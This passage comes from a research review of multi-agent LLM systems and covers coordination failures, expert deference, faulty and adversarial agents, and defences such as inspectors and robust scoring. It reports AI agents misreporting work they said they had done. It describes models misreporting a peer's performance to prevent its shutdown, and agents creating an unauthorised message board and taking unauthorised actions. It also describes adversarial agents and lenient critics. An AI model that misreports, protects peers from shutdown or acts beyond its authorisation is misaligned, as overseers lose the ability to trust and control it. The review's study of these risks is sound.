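HiddenBench's agents could use a fact once another agent had disclosed it, so their main difficulty was finding out what information the others had. Different prompts and longer discussions didn't solve this. Li and colleagues report that a simple structured communication protocol substantially improved results across several model families. *Consilience* proposes a more elaborate remedy, a controller that tracks which evidence has come up in the discussion and which messages only repeat it.

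Agents may also hide their disagreement. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026), each agent gives a private answer and a public one in every round, and chooses whether to share one of its documents. In this setup, the group benefits less from discussion when agents keep their dissent private. A program that collects the private answers could find disagreements that don't appear in the public ones.

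Another option is to send every report to one capable agent. In the flag experiments, the best result came from a GPT-5.4 manager that read reports from GPT-4o observers. The same structure did much worse with GPT-4o as manager, so this remedy depends on a manager that can combine the evidence correctly. When all the facts fit in one context, giving them to a single agent is simpler and, in the experiments above, was far more accurate.

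### Two programmers who can't see each other's code

Agents can share plenty of information and still fail if they don't act on it. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks from 12 open-source projects. Each agent had to add one feature to the same program. The two features were compatible but usually required changes to the same parts of the code. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other at any time. Software then merged their changes, and the pair succeeded only if the merged code passed the tests for both features.

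In the comparison, one agent added both features. The percentages below follow from the number of tasks solved:

| Model | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

A lack of resources probably doesn't explain the drop, since each agent in a pair could take up to 100 actions and raising the limit didn't help.

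In a small test of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent added another feature, as in the main test, success should fall somewhat because the team has more to get right. But at the same success rate per feature, three agents would have scored about 57% and four about 47%, so the actual decline was steeper.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on communication, but this didn't make them more successful. GPT-5 pairs solved 27.9% of tasks with or without messages. Messages did help agents avoid editing the same lines, and with only a standard merge, GPT-5's success rate was 20.4% with messages and 13.9% without. But the researchers' merging software could resolve most of the conflicting edits, which removed the advantage.

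One pair of agents exchanged ten messages and over 3,000 words but still failed over a default setting. They were extending a function that groups a list, for example users by city. One had to add an option, off by default, to treat "CA" and "ca" as different. The other had to add an option to reverse the order. They mostly discussed which lines each would edit. To avoid a clash, the second agent added both options to its own copy, but reported that the case option was on by default. Neither agent noticed the discrepancy. One message confirming the default could have prevented the failure.

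Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause:

- **Expectation (42%).** One agent clearly described its work, but the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. In one case, an agent planned to call its partner's code and knew where the partner would put it, but still wrote its own part as though the code wouldn't be there.
- **Commitment (32%).** An agent didn't do what it had promised. One promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported that it had done so, but the merged program had no such check.
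- **Communication (26%).** The agents didn't exchange the information they needed. One asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and never got an answer.

The researchers repeatedly revised the agents' prompt in response to such failures. The final version told agents to give exact line numbers early, divide up any shared file and send a closing report. The researchers describe the gains as marginal, and the scores in the table already include them. Pairs that began with a plan had conflicts in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% for other pairs, but avoiding conflicts was not enough to make the program work.

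Successful pairs more often made specific agreements that both agents confirmed, such as who would edit which lines. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents should paste the exact code they have promised and test the combined program before finishing, but the researchers did not test these remedies.

The second suggestion would remove the experiment's main restriction. CooperBench agents had to trust each other's reports because they couldn't see each other's work until the end. Carlini's compiler agents regularly merged one another's changes and ran tests, so a broken promise could show up as a failed test. CooperBench therefore shows that its models coordinated poorly through messages alone, and a team with a shared, frequently tested program could do much better.

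### Teams that don't follow their expert

Sometimes one agent knows the answer and tells the others, but they don't adopt it. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* with a classic exercise in which a group that has crashed on the Moon must rank 15 items by their importance for survival. One of the four agents received NASA's expert reasoning about every item. The team voted after four rounds of discussion.

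The team's ranking had 79% more error than the expert's own. Telling the team who the expert was didn't help, as its ranking then had 82% more error. In a similar exercise about a yacht fire, the excess was 56% when the team wasn't told and 59% when it was. According to earlier research cited in the paper, human teams reliably reach the expert's level once they know who the expert is.

One transcript shows how the knowledge was lost. A non-expert agreed to move a portable heating unit up to seventh place. The expert refused, because the crew would be on the light side of the Moon and their spacesuits already controlled temperature. Another non-expert then proposed eighth place as a compromise. Across the Moon transcripts, teams did worse when non-experts proposed more compromises (a correlation of 0.55 with the gap) and better when they deferred more (−0.44). The gap also widened as teams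 grew from two agents to eight.

These exercises used two small, older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. Pappu and colleagues also tested teams that included stronger models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks:

| Method | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | SimpleQA | Humanity's Last Exam | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote without discussion | 83.0% | 73.0% | 44.0% | 14.0% | 61.0% |
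| Team | 86.0% | 76.0% | 51.0% | 28.0% | 63.0% |
| Best single model | 86.5% | 78.0% | 52.0% | 29.0% | 73.5% |
| Team told whom to follow | 86.0% | 83.0% | 60.0% | 36.0% | 75.0% |
| At least one member right | 91.8% | 88.8% | 62.3% | 47.5% | 79.0% |

The paper's summary reports losses of up to 41.1% relative to "the expert", meaning whichever member answers each question correctly. No real team could always know in advance which member that would be, and some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses. The team was only 0.5 to 2 points behind the best single model on four benchmarks, which could be chance, and 10.5 points behind on MATH-500.

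The team also scored higher than the vote on every benchmark. In most earlier tests of discussion, the agents were copies of one model. Here the members differed greatly in ability, so weak models could outvote strong ones. Discussion seems to have given the strong ones more influence.

Pappu and colleagues conclude that the main problem is using expertise rather than identifying it. The survival exercises support this more clearly than the benchmarks do. Telling the team which member was strongest on each question raised accuracy by 7 to 12 points on four of the five benchmarks, and on three of them it closed more than half of the gap to the ideal score.

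This remedy isn't available in practice, because the researchers used the correct answers to decide which agent to name. Letting agents abstain gave similar results, but that version also relied on telling them which agent to follow. A designer could instead skip the discussion and try to predict the best model for each question, but Chen's attempts to learn which model to trust showed that this is difficult too.

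## What happens when one agent is faulty or dishonest?

One faulty or dishonest agent can reduce a team's accuracy only slightly or wipe out most of it. The drop tends to be small when the other agents can check what that agent tells them or get the same information from another source. When they can do neither, accuracy has fallen sharply in experiments, even with current models.

An agent can be faulty or dishonest in different ways. A worker in the joinery firm's team might misread some of the invoices. In a discussion of entry 590, the work on the workshop roof, an agent might argue confidently for the wrong answer, perhaps because someone has tampered with its instructions. A critic might review an error report too leniently because it wrote the report or has worked well with the agent that did.

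### A worker that makes mistakes

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) put one faulty agent into each of six existing systems running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle errors, or inserted errors into its messages. The tasks were programming, mathematics, translation and judging which of two texts was better, all scored from 0 to 100.

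| Structure | How the agents communicate | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | A higher-level agent directs or judges agents that also talk to one another | 5.5 points |
| Flat | The agents all talk to one another | 10.5 points |
| Chain | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7 points |

The ranking was the same with both models and both kinds of fault. The sizes of the losses are less certain, because the paper's conclusion gives larger figures for hierarchical teams (12.1% and 9.2%) without explaining the difference. Programming had the largest average loss, at 22.6 points, and translation the smallest, at 4.7.

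Huang and colleagues think hierarchical teams did best because the higher-level agent saw several versions of the answer. In one of these teams, the faulty agent was one of two debaters, and a judge read both. In the chains, the faulty agent wrote the code. The hierarchical teams' advantage may therefore come more from having a second answer than from having a hierarchy.

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supports this reading with newer models. It tested teams using DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models on 100 web, office and programming tasks. The agents worked normally, but a program dropped, delayed or altered one of their messages. Flat teams succeeded 53.0% of the time, chains 3.3% and hierarchical teams 3.2%, so the hierarchical teams had lost their advantage.

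The hierarchical team in this test had a supervisor and only one worker, so the supervisor had no second answer to compare. The flat team was a chain with one extra connection, which carried an undamaged copy of the worker's findings directly to the agent that made the decision. When the ordinary handoff lost those findings, the flat team succeeded 66.5 percentage points more often than the plain chain. When the fault occurred before the findings reached the extra connection, the difference was less than 0.7 points. The extra connection probably wouldn't protect a team from a faulty worker, because the worker would send the same wrong findings along both routes.

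Replacing the model fixed at most 4.5% of failed runs, while changing to the flat layout fixed 19% to 27%. The scores were very low partly because, on some tasks, a run with the right answer still failed if the required evidence hadn't reached the deciding agent.

Incomplete messages were the hardest faults to notice. When a message lost some of its evidence but remained readable, 76% of the resulting failures produced no immediate warning. If a worker's summary lost its list of invoices, the joinery firm's orchestrator might accept the rest as complete.

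Zhou and colleagues also tried a check that fetched the evidence again if it looked incomplete or inconsistent. In the chain, the check rescued all 18 runs when the fault affected only the first delivery, but none when it affected the repeat delivery too.

### Adding a reviewer

Huang and colleagues tested two protections: telling every agent to challenge what it received, and adding an "inspector" agent that read and corrected all messages. The table shows the programming scores of a chain with an analyst, a coder and a tester.

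| Fault in the coder | No protection | Agents challenge one another | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Rewritten instructions | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Inserted errors | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

Either protection recovered at least three-quarters of the loss. The instruction to challenge others needed no extra agent, which suggests that the agents could already recognise many of the errors but didn't object unless told to. Inserted errors occasionally raised a team's score. An obvious mistake led another agent to ask for a correction, and the revision also fixed an older mistake nearby.

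The inspector was always honest in these tests. A faulty one could do a lot of harm, because it can change every message in the team. Some evidence suggests that faults do more harm in agents higher in the hierarchy. In MetaGPT, the programming score was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty programmer. In another system, it was 25.3 when the agent giving instructions was faulty and 29.3 when the agent following them was. With only 164 problems, either difference could be due to chance.

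A leader can also fail by trusting bad advice. *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems* paired a team leader with an advisor that recommended wrong solutions. According to the study, the main influences on the outcome included the leader's prompt, the task, the number and order of the agents, and their names.

### One persuasive agent in a discussion

*When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, 2026) studied discussions in which one agent argued coherently and confidently for wrong answers. This agent lowered the group's accuracy by 10–40% and raised agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Adding agents or rounds didn't reliably help, and neither did simple warnings in the prompt. Letting agents look up documents could make matters worse, because it made flawed arguments seem more credible.

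How much harm a dishonest agent does depends heavily on which model the honest agents use. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) ran discussions among three agents, who gave first answers and then revised them over four rounds. They compared groups of three honest copies of one model with groups in which a different model replaced one copy. The replacement was either honest or told to defend a plausible wrong answer. The table gives the copies' final accuracy, excluding the replacement.

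| Honest agents | Task | Three honest copies | Honest newcomer | Adversarial newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Hard mathematics | 41.8% | 71.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | Hard mathematics | 74.8% | 81.4% | 74.5% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | Word problems | 40.1% | 43.7% | 33.2% |

The adversary nearly halved the larger Llama's accuracy but had almost no effect on GPT-4.1. The Llama agents were right 43.7% of the time before they read the adversary's first message, 34.2% after one round and 24.4% after two, so further rounds gave the wrong answer more chances to spread. Wynn and colleagues found that agents can abandon right answers even when every member is honest. A member that never concedes adds constant pressure toward one answer.

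It's less clear how much the quality of the argument matters. Nilayam and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 groups four versions of the adversary's message, from a bare wrong answer to an elaborate false derivation, and found no consistent difference. But they tested each version on only 100 problems, and an agent can check a mathematical answer by solving the problem again. Arguments may matter more when answers are harder to check. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) had one agent state a fact and another defend a falsehood before a judge that used the same model. With small open models, the judge could be confidently wrong.

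An agent can mislead others without being dishonest. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three models discussed pictures of plants. Grok 4.20 was among the less accurate and changed its verdict in only 1.3% of cases, yet Qwen-VL cited Grok's reasoning 324 times to explain a change in its own verdict. Because that count includes any changes for the better, it shows how often Grok influenced Qwen-VL but not how often it did harm.

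### Whom should an honest agent believe?

Mixing models may help a group that already contains an adversary. Nilayam and colleagues looked at mathematics problems on which all the honest agents started with the right answer. In a group of three honest Llamas, at least one ended up wrong on 13.6% of these problems. With one adversarial Llama and two honest ones, at least one honest agent ended up wrong on 30.8%. That figure fell to 6.1% when gpt-oss-120b replaced one of the honest Llamas. But gpt-oss-120b is probably better at mathematics, and it was one of the two agents being measured, so the improvement may come from its ability rather than from mixing models.

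Relying on each agent's stated confidence is risky. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested such a method on a group of four GPT-5 agents, two weaker GPT-4o agents and one adversary that always claimed full confidence. On 30 questions of everyday knowledge, the GPT-5 agents' accuracy fell from 85% to 17% when every agent could read every other. Confidence scores improved discussion in the earlier experiments by Zhu and others, but those agents were all honest.

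Lee and colleagues propose that each agent score the others' answers itself. Each agent then ignores up to a set number of the answers that score below its own, starting with the lowest, and revises its answer. With this method, the GPT-5 agents' accuracy fell only from 83% to 82%. The adversary can no longer vouch for itself, but the method still depends on the honest agents recognising bad answers. It also mainly prevented losses in accuracy, since the group's average on mathematics rose only from 53.7% to 54.1%.

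Models that reason before they answer may be harder to mislead. *Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) found that they held their initial beliefs more firmly. However, they were also much more persuasive when other agents could see their reasoning, which would help a reasoning model that was wrong persuade the others.

### Critics that are too lenient

A critic can fail by approving work that it should reject, even if it makes no false argument. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate actions such as code changes. Each model saw the action either in a fresh context or as something it had just done in the same conversation. The models often rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own. This differs from a general preference for their own style, because the content of the action didn't change.

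In one programming test, a model judging code changes in a fresh context rated a working change above a faulty one about 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when the model rated each change in the same reply where it had written the code. In another test, a model's bias toward its own work made it five times as likely to approve code that followed a hidden malicious instruction. More reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias.

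Merely telling a model that it had written the action had little effect. The bias was weak or absent when the action actually came from another model or a person. A company that tests its critic on a fixed set of mistakes made by others could therefore overestimate how well the critic will review its own work. A fresh context avoids the conversational cue, but in Song's small experiment it did not clearly help reviewers find planted errors.

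Models can also be lenient toward other agents. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave eight leading models tasks that, if done as assigned, would lead to another model being shut down. Nobody asked them to protect the other model, but all eight sometimes did, for example by misreporting its performance. They did so more often if it had been cooperative in the past.

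*Peer preservation in LLMs a replication and deep dive* repeated the tests on five of the models. The effect went in the same direction in most scenarios, but its size varied, and for Gemini 3 Flash the size differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. Four models protected a human employee who might lose a job about as much as they protected another AI, which makes loyalty among AI systems a less likely explanation.

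Controlled comparisons across several tasks provide fairly strong evidence that models are lenient towards their own recent actions. Models also protected their peers in the scenarios tested, but the reviewer's verdict had unusually serious consequences in those scenarios, so we can't infer from them how often a critic would approve a colleague's faulty code in ordinary work.

Neither result shows agents agreeing to deceive someone, but the replication mentions a real incident in which OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had set up an unauthorised message board and took unauthorised actions to help one another. We can't judge from one incident how common such cooperation is, but this one shows that agents may communicate in ways their designers didn't plan.

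### Which arrangements contain the damage?

None of these studies tested the same faulty or dishonest agent in all four arrangements (a vote, a discussion, a team with an orchestrator, and a writer–critic pair). Comparisons among the four therefore rely on measurements from different experiments and on inference.

| Arrangement | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Vote without discussion | Not tested directly | A bad member controls only its own vote |
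| Discussion | One adversary halved the accuracy of Llama agents but barely affected GPT-4.1 | The harm is greater when answers are hard to check |
| Orchestrator and workers | Hierarchical teams lost least in one study and did as badly as chains in another | An orchestrator contains a worker's errors only if it can compare or check the work, and its own errors can affect everything |
| Writer and critic | An honest inspector recovered most of the loss in a programming team, but models were too lenient with their own recent work | A critic protects much less if it shares the writer's blind spots or has a reason to approve |

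In the earlier voting example, independent agents were each right 80% of the time. Now suppose there are two possible answers and one of the voters always picks the wrong one.

| Voters | All honest | One always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89.6% | 64.0% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 94.4% |

If one of three voters is bad, the group does worse than a single honest agent, because both honest members have to be right. With five voters, the group does only slightly better than one honest agent, and with nine the bad vote matters little. Copies of one model share many of their errors, so a real group would gain less from the extra voters.
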